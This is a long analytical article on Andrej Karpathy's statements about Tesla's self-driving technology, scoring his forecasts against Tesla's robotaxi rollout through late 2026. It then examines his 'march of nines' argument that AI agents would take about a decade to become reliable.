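# Andrej Karpathy's statements on Tesla self-driving and the "march of nines"

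## What Karpathy said about self-driving while at Tesla, 2017 to 2022

Andrej Karpathy is a Slovak-Canadian AI researcher who ran the computer vision side of Tesla's self-driving programme from June 2017 to July 2022. Before that he earned a doctorate at Stanford on neural networks that connect images with language, taught the university's first deep learning course and helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hired him as director of artificial intelligence and Autopilot vision. In 2025 Karpathy drew on his Tesla years to argue that AI systems in general become reliable in "nines" (90% success is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three), and that each nine takes about as much work as the one before. He used this "march of nines" to support his view that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, would take a decade to develop. The argument's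 credibility depends partly on how well he judged Tesla's technology while he was building it.

Tesla sells two packages of driving software. Autopilot, the basic one, keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) costs extra and also works on city streets. Since 2024 Tesla has included "Supervised" in its name because the driver must still watch the road. Engineers grade such systems on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, a human supervises at all times. Both packages were at this level throughout Karpathy's time at Tesla. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set conditions, such as one city in fair weather, and needs no human.

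A Level 2 car may make the same left turn as a Level 4 car, so a video of the turn is weak evidence of the car's level. The important question is how often the car would go wrong with nobody watching. The usual measure is interventions, or disengagements, when the human takes over from the software. A critical intervention prevents a likely crash or a serious violation. In 2019, the CleanTechnica column *Tesla Autonomy Day* interpreted Tesla's plan as studying the takeovers, fixing their causes, and continuing until almost none remained.

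Karpathy was responsible for perception at Tesla. In an October 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, transcribed as *Lex Friedman Podcast*, he recalled that when he arrived, Tesla was replacing the vision system of an outside supplier, Mobileye, and two people were training deep neural networks on workstations at their feet. He built up a vision team, a computing cluster and an annotation staff that grew from roughly zero to a thousand. By 2021, Ashok Elluswamy led planning, which decides what the car should do about what it sees, and he presented it separately in *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021). Many of Karpathy's most confident statements are about perception and are easy to misread as statements about driving as a whole.

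### Autonomy Day and the data engine

On 22 April 2019, Musk and his engineers addressed investors and journalists at an event called Autonomy Day, according to University of Michigan Library's *Under the Hood*. The machine-made transcript of Karpathy's talk, *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, merges Musk's interjections with Karpathy's sentences without naming the speaker. Some of the most excited lines are Musk's. CleanTechnica's liveblog, *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes*, attributes to him the boast that the network predicts, with very high accuracy, paths it cannot see.

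Karpathy spent most of his time teaching. A neural network starts out knowing nothing, he explained, and engineers cannot simply tell it that lane markings matter and trees do not. They can only show it labelled examples, and a random sample of driving is mostly straight highway. The hard part is finding the unusual cases. His name for Tesla's way of finding them was the "data engine", a loop that works as follows:

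1. Staff label a first set of images, and engineers train a network on it and install it in cars.
2. Software in the cars flags likely mistakes, for instance when the network is uncertain or the driver intervenes.
3. Engineers add the flagged case to a set of tests, so that they can check whether later versions get it right.
4. They query Tesla's customer cars for many more images resembling it.
5. Staff label those images and add them to the training data.
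6. Engineers retrain the network, install it again and repeat.

Karpathy gave the example of a car with a bicycle on its rear rack. The early network detected a car and a bicycle as two separate objects, which didn't help the planning software predict where each would go next. The team collected similar images from the fleet and labelled each car and its bicycle as a single car, and the detector improved.

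Some training labels need no human annotator. To train the network to predict when another car would cut in, Tesla had its cars send recordings of nearby cars changing lanes. Rewinding each recording by a second or so gave the correct answer. The team gathered about half a million images this way, then ran the trained network in "shadow mode", where it made predictions without controlling the car. Tesla used the wrong predictions as new training data. After several rounds, about three months before the talk, it let the network influence the driving.

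Karpathy gave figures for the loop in June 2021, in a keynote at a workshop of the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's main conference. The training set for Tesla's new camera-only network held one million ten-second videos and six billion labelled objects, and filled 1.5 petabytes, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021). That is about 2,800 hours of video and 6,000 labels per clip, so the count presumably includes the same car once for each frame. The flagging software used 221 hand-written triggers, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*, and the data went through seven rounds of shadow mode in customers' cars. Large networks that were too slow to run in a car did much of the labelling offline, where they could use both earlier and later frames of a clip. People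 then corrected the results.

In 2019, at a conference for users of the machine learning library PyTorch, Karpathy described an aim called "Operation Vacation". The team would automate so much of the training that it could almost sit back while the networks improved, in Electrek's paraphrase. At CVPR two years later, an attendee asked whether the team could also automate the triggers, which had taken four months to develop, according to TechTalks. Karpathy thought that would be very tricky. He said the fact that tunnel entrances are a problem is "something semantic that you as a person have to intuit". So a person still had to notice each new kind of failure before the loop could address it, and people are slowest to notice rare failures.

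### The nines in 2019

Karpathy's closing slide at Autonomy Day was about reliability. Tesla wanted Level 4 and Level 5 systems (Level 5 means driving anywhere, without set conditions), which would have to handle situations in "99.99" per cent of cases. He said the last few nines would be "very tricky and very difficult" (*Tesla Autonomy Day 2019* has "nights" for "nines"). He showed examples of what a network would have to handle to get there, starting with ordinary cars and moving on to bicycles on cars, cars on cars, and cars upside down or in the air. He argued that progress is proportional to how often a company encounters such things, and that Tesla's fleet encountered them far more often than any competitor's, "which is why we're going to do extremely well". He was therefore already talking about nines six years before his 2025 argument, but he didn't yet make any claim about how much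 work each nine takes.

Coverage of another 2019 talk, *Multi-Task Learning in the Wilderness*, includes a higher figure, 99.999%, which allows a tenth as many failures as 99.99%. This figure should not be attributed to Karpathy, because Morris, in *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot*, wrote in his own voice that nothing less than 99.999% accuracy would do. He did not say what had to be that accurate. The words he quoted from Karpathy are about the data engine and Summon, a feature that brings a parked car to its owner: "It's the best … when it works."

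Karpathy discussed rare cases again in February 2020 at Scaled ML, a machine learning conference. Self Driving Cars 360's *Andrej Karpathy, head of AI at Tesla, talks Full-Self Driving challenges* reported that he used the example of stop signs, which have surprisingly many variants on real roads.

### The case for cameras alone

Most other developers fit their cars with lidar, which measures distance by laser, alongside cameras and radar. Karpathy argued against lidar at Autonomy Day, reminding the audience that they had driven there by eye: "you were not shooting lasers out of your eyes". He said a few laser points cannot show whether an object on the road is a plastic bag or a tyre, or whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone, and that signs and traffic lights are made to be seen. Since a car needs powerful vision anyway, he argued, lidar was a "shortcut" that makes for quick demos and,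 as quoted in Leftlane News' *Tesla*, a "false sense of progress".

He also had to show that cameras can measure distance, and he described three ways to do it. Software can triangulate from successive frames as the car moves. Engineers can train a network on distances that radar has measured. They can also train it on unlabelled video and require only that its depth estimates agree from one frame to the next.

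By 2021 Karpathy's case for cameras centred on maps. He told the CVPR audience that competitors first survey every street with lidar and then locate the car on the resulting high-definition map, and that keeping such maps current would be "unscalable". He admitted that a camera system is harder to build, but said that once it works it could in principle drive anywhere. In March of that year he had said on the *Robot Brains* podcast, "I would rather trade sensors for data", as quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla AI Director Discusses Full Self-Driving on ‘The Robot Brains’ Podcast* (2021).

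Tesla dropped radar next, and had begun shipping cars without it three weeks before the CVPR keynote. Karpathy's reason was accuracy. He said vision had become something like a hundred times better, so radar now mostly contributed noise. InsideEVs explained that radar can register a manhole cover or the shadow of an overpass as an obstacle, which may be why some cars brake for nothing. Asked whether networks could judge depth and velocity without help, Karpathy called Tesla's internal answer "an unequivocal yes". In the same passage, as TechTalks reports it, he said that with large, clean and diverse data "success is guaranteed", but he was talking about training networks to perceive, not about a car driving itself. The team still used radar readings offline to check the labels.

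In 2022 he gave Fridman a different sort of reason. He said every sensor needs suppliers, firmware, calibration and people to maintain it, and distracts a team that should be working on vision. He also said Tesla had compared results with and without radar, and the difference "was not massive". This argument is consistent with the one he made in 2021, but it is about cost and focus rather than accuracy.

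For nearly two decades, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, engineers agreed that a safe automated car needs several kinds of sensor, because each covers for the weaknesses of the others. Karpathy's argument that a car must see well does not really answer this, because lidar may still catch what cameras miss even if it cannot replace them. He also tended to treat lidar and pre-made maps as one package, although a car can use lidar to measure distances without a stored map. Human drivers show only that eyes are enough when combined with a human brain. His economic argument holds up better. As Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to put them in every car it sells, and every car then collects data.

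### Claims of progress

Karpathy gave his most detailed progress report at AI Day, a Tesla recruiting event on 19 August 2021. He said that when he joined, the car mostly drove forward in a single highway lane, and its networks processed one image at a time. Hand-written code then combined the results from the different cameras. This approach broke down when Tesla tried to make cars navigate parking lots on their own, because small errors in an image become large errors on the ground.

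The replacement network took in images from all eight cameras at once and directly produced a three-dimensional model of the surroundings. For each point on the ground, it learned which parts of which images to use. It also had two kinds of memory. One stored what the cameras saw every few hundredths of a second, so that a car stayed in the model while hidden behind another. The other stored it each time the Tesla had travelled a fixed distance, so that a lane marking was still available after a long wait at a red light. In the clip Karpathy showed, the new network's velocity estimates almost exactly matched the radar's.

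That is good evidence of better perception, but Karpathy gave weaker evidence about driving as a whole. At CVPR he said that engineers found drives without any intervention "fairly routine", but immediately added that he meant in sparsely populated areas, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*. He came closest to giving a rate after he left Tesla, when he told Fridman that the drive from Palo Alto to San Francisco had required three or four interventions in 2017. The distance is about 35 miles, so that is roughly one intervention every ten miles. He gave no comparable number for 2022, only the phrase "pretty competent system".

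### Forecasts, and the question of a date

The table sorts his main statements into descriptions of method, claims of progress and forecasts.

| Date and venue | Method | Progress | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019, Autonomy Day | Data engine; depth from cameras | Cut-in detector working in customers' cars | Last nines very difficult; Tesla will do "extremely well" |
| 2019, conference talks | Operation Vacation; many tasks in one network | Summon is "the best … when it works" | None reported |
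| February 2020, Scaled ML | Vision instead of lidar maps; rare stop signs | None reported | None reported |
| March 2021, *Robot Brains* | More data instead of more sensors | None reported | Major gains in automation within a few years (reporter's paraphrase) |
| June 2021, CVPR | Triggers, automatic labelling, shadow mode | Vision about 100 times better than radar; zero-intervention drives in sparsely populated areas | A film set in 2035 is "pretty prescient" |
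| August 2021, AI Day | One network for eight cameras, with memory | Video network matches radar on velocity | Vision and planning will eventually train as one system |
| October 2022, Fridman interview | Full cost of each sensor | From three or four interventions to a "pretty competent system" | Self-driving is "tractable", Tesla is "on track", some rivals will drop lidar |

Karpathy showed a frame from the scene in *I, Robot* in which Will Smith's character is about to drive by hand and his passenger is shocked. He said this was "not very far from truth", noted that the story takes place in 2035, and called it a "pretty prescient prediction". He was therefore endorsing the idea that driving by hand will seem strange by about 2035. Self-driving cars would have to be common some years earlier for that to happen, so the remark implies a rough latest date for when they become common. He made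 the remark in passing while introducing a talk, and did not specify a company, SAE level or place.

In the published transcripts and press accounts of these talks, Karpathy comes no closer than this to giving a date for full autonomy. At Autonomy Day, Musk promised robotaxis for the following year. Karpathy spoke on the same stage but did not repeat the deadline in his talk. He told the *Robot Brains* podcast that Musk "wants the future yesterday".

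When Fridman asked him for a forecast in 2022, Karpathy replied that people can estimate how long a bridge will take because they have built a million bridges, but nobody had yet built self-driving, which made it "really hard to forecast". Fridman pointed out that Musk makes forecasts anyway. Karpathy then made what he called an easy prediction: the problem was tractable, it was going to work, and the Tesla team was "definitely on track". He based this on the progress he had seen in roughly five years at Tesla and the amount of data and computing power the team was by then using. His recent experience at Tesla gives his view some weight, though he also said he loved the company and might go back.

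Earlier in the same interview, he had been more guarded about the difficulty. He said driving is hard because the car must predict what other people will do, and even what they are thinking. He placed those problems late in the march of nines, as rare cases that eventually become important.

Speaking of ambitious goals, he also told Fridman that a problem ten times bigger is usually only two or three times harder, because it forces a change of approach. He did not apply this rule to reliability. If it held there, total effort would double or triple with each added nine, growing faster than in his later argument, where each nine takes the same amount of work.

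His most checkable forecast in the interview was that some of the other companies using lidar were "probably going to drop it". He said lidar was costly and added no information a car needed.

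## What Tesla put on the road, and how the statements score

When Karpathy left Tesla in July 2022, every car the company had sold still needed an attentive driver. Tesla first carried passengers with no employee on board in January 2026, in Austin, Texas. Its customers must still supervise their own cars.

### From FSD Beta to driverless taxis

In October 2020 Tesla released FSD Beta, its first software for city streets, to a small group of owners. Tesla began removing radar in May 2021. The beta had grown to 160,000 testers in the United States and Canada by September 2022, and that November Tesla opened it to every North American owner who had paid for the software.

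Tesla then made three large recalls under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and carried out all three by updating software. In February 2022 it disabled a setting that let about 54,000 cars roll slowly through stop signs. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars because FSD Beta could break traffic law at junctions, for instance by going straight from a turn-only lane. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Only the February 2023 recall provides much evidence of how well the software drove, because Tesla had programmed the rolling stops on purpose and the Autopilot recall concerned driver attention.

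Until 2024, hand-written code made many of the car's decisions. Early that year Tesla replaced it on city streets with an "end-to-end" network, which takes in camera images and puts out driving commands. Highway driving followed at the end of September, according to Fortune (2025). The change fulfilled Karpathy's 2021 forecast that vision and planning would eventually train as one system. Tesla also added "Supervised" to the product's name in 2024.

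The Austin taxi service opened in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*), and an employee rode in each to stop it if necessary. Tesla began withdrawing these employees on 22 January 2026. The Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, joined the service on 3 September (苏, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, 2026). NHTSA has sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. By 3 November the taxis ran in eight cities in Texas, Florida and California, according to a Tesla announcement reported by 界面新闻 (*特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营*, 2026). Tesla cannot offer paid driverless rides in California.

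The size of the driverless fleet depends on which cars are counted. Kothari put it at more than 1,300 vehicles in early December, using a figure from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that combines public records with riders' sightings. IT之家 reported in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) that Texas alone had 1,507 Teslas on its register of automated vehicles in mid-November, compared with 1,321 Waymos. However, a registered car may not be carrying anyone. Hale (2026) reported in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that the register held 1,107 Cybercabs by the end of November, of which riders had logged 518.

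On 2 December Tesla also claimed 10 million autonomous miles, without saying whether supervised miles count. Its first robotaxi safety report, summarised in DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), covered about 3.1 million miles up to 18 October. If the fleet had kept up the pace of its best week until then, 558,000 miles, it would have reached only about 6.7 million by December. For the claim to be true, either weekly mileage grew by around 17% every week, which is possible for so young a service, or the total includes some supervised miles.

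Customers' own cars remain at Level 2. About 1.74 million people subscribed to FSD (Supervised) in the third quarter of 2026. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, told investors in October that the robotaxi software would reach customers with version 15 and mentioned the second quarter of 2027. Cars with Hardware 3, the computer Tesla introduced in 2019, will need a new computer first.

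The table compares Tesla with Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's fleet size comes from Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, its service area from Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026), and both companies' weekly miles from Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026).

| | Tesla | Waymo |
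|---|---|---|
| Fleet | More than 1,300 (December 2026) | About 4,000 (October 2026) |
| Area | Eight cities | 15 US metropolitan areas |
| Driverless miles per week | 558,000 (best week to mid-October 2026) | 3.90 million (average, April to June 2026) |
| Total driverless miles | About 3.1 million (18 October 2026) | 271.3 million (June 2026) |

Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Hubbard (2026) used state data to calculate, in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September.

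### How often the software fails

Karpathy recalled roughly one intervention every ten miles in 2017. The best-known public figures since then come from the FSD Community Tracker, where volunteer Tesla owners report their drives. In January 2025 it showed 40 city miles per critical intervention, up from 21 for older versions. In July, Fortune (2025) reported a figure of about 340 miles for city and highway driving combined. City miles per critical intervention then peaked at 4,109 with version 14.1 in October 2025 and fell to 809 after version 14.2.

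In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth examined that rise and fall in data up to May 2026 and found that the headline figure for version 14.3 was still near version 13 levels. The sample is a more likely explanation than software getting that much worse. Critical interventions are rare, so a few reports can move the average a lot. Owners also decide for themselves which interventions were critical, and those who try a release first may drive on different roads from those who install it later.

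Going from 10 miles between interventions to 340 is about one and a half nines in eight years, and going from 10 to 809 is nearly two. Both comparisons exaggerate the progress in one respect, because Karpathy was counting every intervention on one route, whereas the tracker figures include only critical ones. They also understate it, because the newer software drives on far more difficult streets.

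Tesla's own number is much higher. In August 2026 it said FSD (Supervised) could go more than 25,000 miles between interventions, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories. The post doesn't define an intervention. Even if the number is right, a fleet that drives 35 million miles a day, the figure Basenor gives, would need a human to intervene about 1,400 times a day.

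A driverless car can need help often and still be safe, provided it can stop and wait. Waymo's cars in California sent remote staff 4.9 requests for help per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. Whether a car is ready to drive alone therefore depends mainly on how often it fails when it can't safely stop and wait for help, which miles per intervention doesn't show.

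Crash figures are closer to that, but they have problems too. For supervised driving, Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, but this measures the human and the software together. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 driver-assistance crashes reported for July 2026, four of them fatal. This is a raw count, and the fleet's FSD subscriptions had grown by two thirds in a year.

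EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) counted 14 robotaxi crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles and compared this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because people don't report many minor crashes to the police. But the robotaxis still had employees on board to prevent crashes, which makes the software look safer than it is.

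Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reported a total of 43 crashes by the end of September 2026 in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. In 24 of them there was no employee in the car, and in five of the 43 a remote employee was driving. Motorhead stressed that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage rose faster. Tesla cited about 380,000 driverless miles in late July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and nearly two million by the end of September. That is roughly one crash per 40,000 miles through July and one per 100,000 in August and September. The numbers are small, but the driverless cars appear to have been improving.

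They also make Tesla's phrase "zero notable incidents" hard to interpret, since NHTSA's files already listed several crashes by then. In the October safety report, Tesla went further and claimed no injuries, against a baseline of nine injury crashes for human drivers over the same distance. In the NHTSA reports, Motorhead found a driverless crash that put someone in hospital. If Tesla's baseline is sound, one injury crash instead of nine would still be a good result, but Tesla chose the baseline. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months, too few to compare with anything.

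### How driving by camera turned out

Tesla's taxis use neither lidar nor radar. They carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, so Karpathy was right that a car can do this with cameras. People still dispute how safely it can do so and in what conditions.

The early signs were mixed. Removing radar was expected to reduce unnecessary braking, among other benefits. In February 2022, nine months after the removal began, NHTSA opened an investigation into sudden braking in recent Model 3 and Model Y cars, after 354 complaints. In October 2024 it opened another, into four FSD crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, where one would expect a camera to do worst. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In Tesla's favor, NHTSA said in May 2026 that recent Model Ys were the first cars to pass its new benchmark for driver-assistance systems.

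Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) argued that cameras "aren't enough" for safe driverless service at scale. Lidar measures shapes to the millimetre, cameras detect signs and the colours of lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. It also defends detailed maps, which Karpathy had called unscalable. Waymo treats a map as one more input and updates it automatically. The company has expanded to 15 metropolitan areas, which is good evidence that maps have not stopped it from growing, but not that it could cover every road.

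Waymo has shown that its mixture of sensors works, but not that cameras alone can't, and it has an obvious interest in claiming that they can't. Comparing crash rates is suggestive at best. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, however minor. Tesla's 24 driverless crashes in nearly two million miles come to about 12 per million. But Tesla's service is far younger and runs in different cities, and Waymo has a separate system that checks every planned path before the car follows it. Any of these differences could explain the gap, even if lidar made no difference.

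Karpathy forecast that some rivals would drop lidar, and at least one did. The Chinese carmaker XPeng left it out of new models from late 2024. Those were driver-assistance cars, however, and Waymo kept its lidar.

### Would Tesla overtake Waymo?

In September 2024, Karpathy predicted on the technology podcast *No Priors* that Tesla would overtake Waymo. He argued that Tesla had a software problem and Waymo had a hardware problem, and that software problems are easier. Tesla had already sold millions of cars with cameras and computers, so one good enough update could make them all self-driving, while Waymo would have to buy and equip each car. He made much the same argument in October 2025.

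It has not happened yet. Waymo has about three times as many cars as Tesla and drives about seven times as many driverless miles. Musk said in October 2026 that the race "was never a real contest". He was replying to a chart that showed 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week for Tesla and 406,000 for Waymo. The chart used Tesla's best week but, as Lambert pointed out, Waymo's average for April to June.

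Tesla's case rests on growth and manufacturing. Sixteen months before that chart, Tesla had about a dozen taxis with employees inside. Its Texas factory has installed capacity for more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, and it has announced a Berlin plant to build up to a million a year from 2029. Waymo reportedly hopes to have 20,000 cars in total by the end of 2027. If Tesla's software becomes good enough to run everywhere, Tesla could deploy cars in numbers Waymo could not soon match.

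However, Tesla has not grown in the way Karpathy described. Like Waymo, it has expanded one city at a time with its own cars, and no software update has turned a customer's car into a taxi. Owners of Hardware 3 cars also have a hardware problem. It is also unclear whether a shortage of cars limits Waymo. In California its rides fell by 3% in the third quarter while its mileage rose by 18%, and its cars drove almost half their miles empty. Among other explanations, Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand.

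Karpathy's diagnosis that Tesla has a software problem looks better supported. Tesla has registered about twice as many Cybercabs in Texas as riders have seen, as one would expect if it could build cars faster than it could trust them on the road. Part of that gap is the delay before newly registered cars enter service, because 285 of the Cybercabs were registered on a single day in late November. Karpathy set no near date for Tesla to overtake Waymo, so it may still happen.

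### The scorecard

| Claim | Speaker | Date | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last nines will be very difficult | Karpathy | April 2019 | First driverless rides in January 2026; customers still supervise | Met |
| Tesla will do "extremely well" | Karpathy | April 2019 | No measure or date to check | Too vague to score |
| Cars can drive without lidar or radar | Karpathy | 2019 to 2021 | Camera-only taxis run without drivers in some cities; relative safety unsettled | Met |
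| Driving by hand will seem strange by about 2035 | Karpathy | June 2021 | Names no company, level or place | Too vague to score |
| Vision and planning will train as one system | Karpathy | August 2021 | Tesla made the change in 2024 | Met |
| Self-driving is tractable | Karpathy | October 2022 | Waymo, Tesla and others run driverless taxis; Waymo already did in 2022 | Met |
| Tesla is "definitely on track" | Karpathy | October 2022 | No schedule to compare it with | Too vague to score |
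| Some rivals will drop lidar | Karpathy | October 2022 | XPeng did; Waymo did not | Met |
| Tesla will overtake Waymo | Karpathy | September 2024 | Waymo drives about seven times as many driverless miles | Not met so far |
| FSD will be "feature complete" in 2019 | Musk | February 2019 | City-street software reached a few testers in October 2020 | Late |
| A million robotaxis in 2020 | Musk | April 2019 | None in 2020; more than 1,300 now | Not met |
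| Hardware 3 is enough for unsupervised driving | Musk | 2019 | Musk conceded in April 2026 that it is not | Not met |
| Driverless taxis in Austin in June 2025 | Musk | January 2025 | Opened on time with employees on board; driverless from January 2026 | Late |
| Customers' cars unsupervised by the end of 2025 | Musk | October 2025 | Still supervised | Not met |

Electrek reported the last of these promises as Tesla was releasing version 14.

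Karpathy scores much better than Musk, partly because he made safer claims. The claims he got right are about which methods would work, and none has a deadline. His claim that the problem was tractable was low-risk in 2022, when Waymo was already carrying passengers in cars with no driver. The scorecard is therefore good evidence of his technical judgement but almost no evidence of his ability to estimate how long things take.

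### Deadlines announced beside him

Whether Karpathy shares any blame for Musk's deadlines depends on what one expects of a technical leader. At Autonomy Day, Musk gave the date and Karpathy explained why the technology would work, so critics can reasonably object that the audience could take his explanation as support for the date. Customers were also paying for such promises, with FSD priced at $5,000 in 2019 and $15,000 by September 2022. Karpathy presumably knew how often the cars needed help, yet he gave his figure for 2017 only after he left Tesla.

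In Karpathy's defence, he ran perception, while Musk set the schedule and sold the product. An employee who contradicts the chief executive in public is unlikely to keep the job or any influence over the system's safety. What Karpathy told Musk in private is unknown. Karpathy also warned from the same stage that the last nines would be very difficult.

Musk set the deadlines, so they should not count as Karpathy's forecasts. But Karpathy's warning was too general to correct the promise of a million robotaxis within about a year. If the audience had heard "one intervention every ten miles", they could have judged the promise for themselves.

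## The "march of nines" argument that agents would take a decade, 2023 to 2025

After he left Tesla, Karpathy began to use self-driving as a warning to people who expected useful AI agents soon. He gave the warning in a talk that probably dates from 2023, in a keynote in June 2025 and in an interview that October. He said from the start that agents would take a decade, but he added the claim that every nine takes the same amount of work only in the interview.

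### Easy to demo, a decade to build

The early talk resurfaced in mid-2026, when the Chinese AI blog AI寒武纪 presented it as Karpathy's latest thinking in *Karpathy最新Agent观点*. It is almost certainly older, and 2023 is the year that best fits the circumstantial evidence. Karpathy describes, as an insider, which training ideas OpenAI had already tried, and according to Electrek (2025) he returned to OpenAI only briefly, in 2023. He also tells developers that they probably won't need reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to build agents. That was a reasonable view in 2023, but by 2025 he was treating reinforcement learning as a normal stage of training.

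In the talk, Karpathy drew on his own failed project from 2016, when he and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train agents to book flights and order food on very simple web pages, using a keyboard and mouse. The agents pressed keys and clicked almost at random, so they hardly ever earned a reward and had little to learn from. Karpathy concluded that the team should have built language models first.

By the time of the talk, language models existed and agents were popular again. Karpathy warned that some products are easy to imagine and demonstrate but very hard to finish. He said a team can fairly easily show a car driving itself around the block, but turning that into a product takes a decade. He expected the same of agents and told developers to prepare for ten years of work. If he said this in 2023, the ten years end in 2033. In 2025 he again said a decade, which moves the end to 2035. His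 estimate did not shrink as agents improved, so it looks more like a general impression of difficulty than a prediction of a specific date.

Karpathy (2025) told the story behind the warning in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk at a June 2025 event for students held by the start-up investor Y Combinator. He recalled that in 2013 a friend at Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, took him for a half-hour drive on the highways and streets of Palo Alto, and nobody had to intervene. He thought self-driving was imminent, "and here we are 12 years later", with engineers still working on it. He said he got "very concerned" when he heard people call 2025 the year of agents, and that he preferred "the decade of agents".

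Karpathy's dates for the ride vary. In October he dated it to "2014 or something like that", but also to when he was joining Tesla, which was 2017. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025), a summary first pieced together from the audience's posts, gives 2014 for the June version, but in the transcript Karpathy says 2013 twice and counts twelve years from it. The argument works with either year, because one perfect ride is weak evidence whenever it took place. A car that failed on every second ride would still have given half its passengers the same impression.

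Wang also recorded a line from the talk, "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In the Python programming language, "any" is true if at least one item on a list is true, and "all" is true only if every item is. So a demo needs just one good drive, while a product needs every drive to be good. No real product meets that standard, so it helps to measure reliability in nines instead.

Karpathy had a newer example in MenuGen, his app that makes pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. It ran on his laptop after a few hours, but he needed another week to add logins, payments and hosting. He spent that week clicking through settings pages. An agent that could operate a browser well would save most of that time, but it would not fix the rare failures that delay self-driving.

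In June, he advised building products with partial autonomy, in which AI does the work and a person checks it. He wanted them to have an "autonomy slider", a control for how much to delegate, and used Tesla's Autopilot as an example. An agent that produced a thousand lines of code at once was little use to him because he still had to check every line. He expected developers to move the slider gradually towards full autonomy over roughly the next decade, reducing supervision as they went.

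### The argument in the October interview

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why agents would take a decade. Karpathy's standard for an agent was an employee or intern one would hire. He said the agents of the time lacked intelligence, could not handle enough kinds of input besides text, and could not use a computer properly. They also lacked continual learning, meaning they did not remember what they were told.

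Karpathy had recently tried the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on nanochat, his small imitation of ChatGPT, and found them "net unhelpful", as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted. They wrote routine code well but kept treating his unusual code as if it were the standard version common in their internet training data. This is a weakness, but nanochat is one unusual project, and Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents after December 2025.

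Patel asked why these problems should take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy cited about 15 years of watching people in AI make predictions and seeing how they turned out. He said the problems were solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me". Patel raised self-driving more than an hour and a half later, and Karpathy said it had reinforced his timelines. His ten-year estimate therefore depends mainly on the missing abilities and his intuition, so someone could reject the march of nines and still accept the estimate.

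The self-driving argument itself goes roughly as follows:

1. A system that works 90% of the time is good enough for an impressive demo.
2. Where failures are expensive, a product needs several more nines.
3. Each nine takes about as much work as the one before.
4. Failures are expensive in much of the work people want from agents, such as writing production code, the code that real users depend on.
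5. In 2025, agents were closer to the demo than to the product.
6. So agents that can do this work unsupervised need several more rounds of work, each as large as the last.

Engineers have long counted reliability in nines, and Karpathy did not claim to have coined the phrase "march of nines". The third premise is the most important because it explains why people who have just seen a good demo will underestimate the time left. The demo looks like 90% of the job, but it is only a fifth of the job if the product needs five nines.

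The argument's premises are not enough to derive a ten-year estimate, which also depends on how many nines an agent must have and how quickly engineers can add them.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each nine costs an amount of work c. After a total amount of work W, the failure rate is

failure rate = 10^(−W/c)

The system fails 10% of the time when W equals c, 1% at 2c, and 0.1% at 3c.

Patel said a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. If trips are 10 miles long, that is one failure in 40,000 trips, or about 4.6 nines. A demo that succeeds on 90% of trips has one nine, so it needs 3.6 more. Karpathy thought Tesla had gone through two or three nines in five years. At that rate, the remaining 3.6 would take six to nine years. This is close to his estimate of a decade, but the result depends on three things that the formula does not determine.

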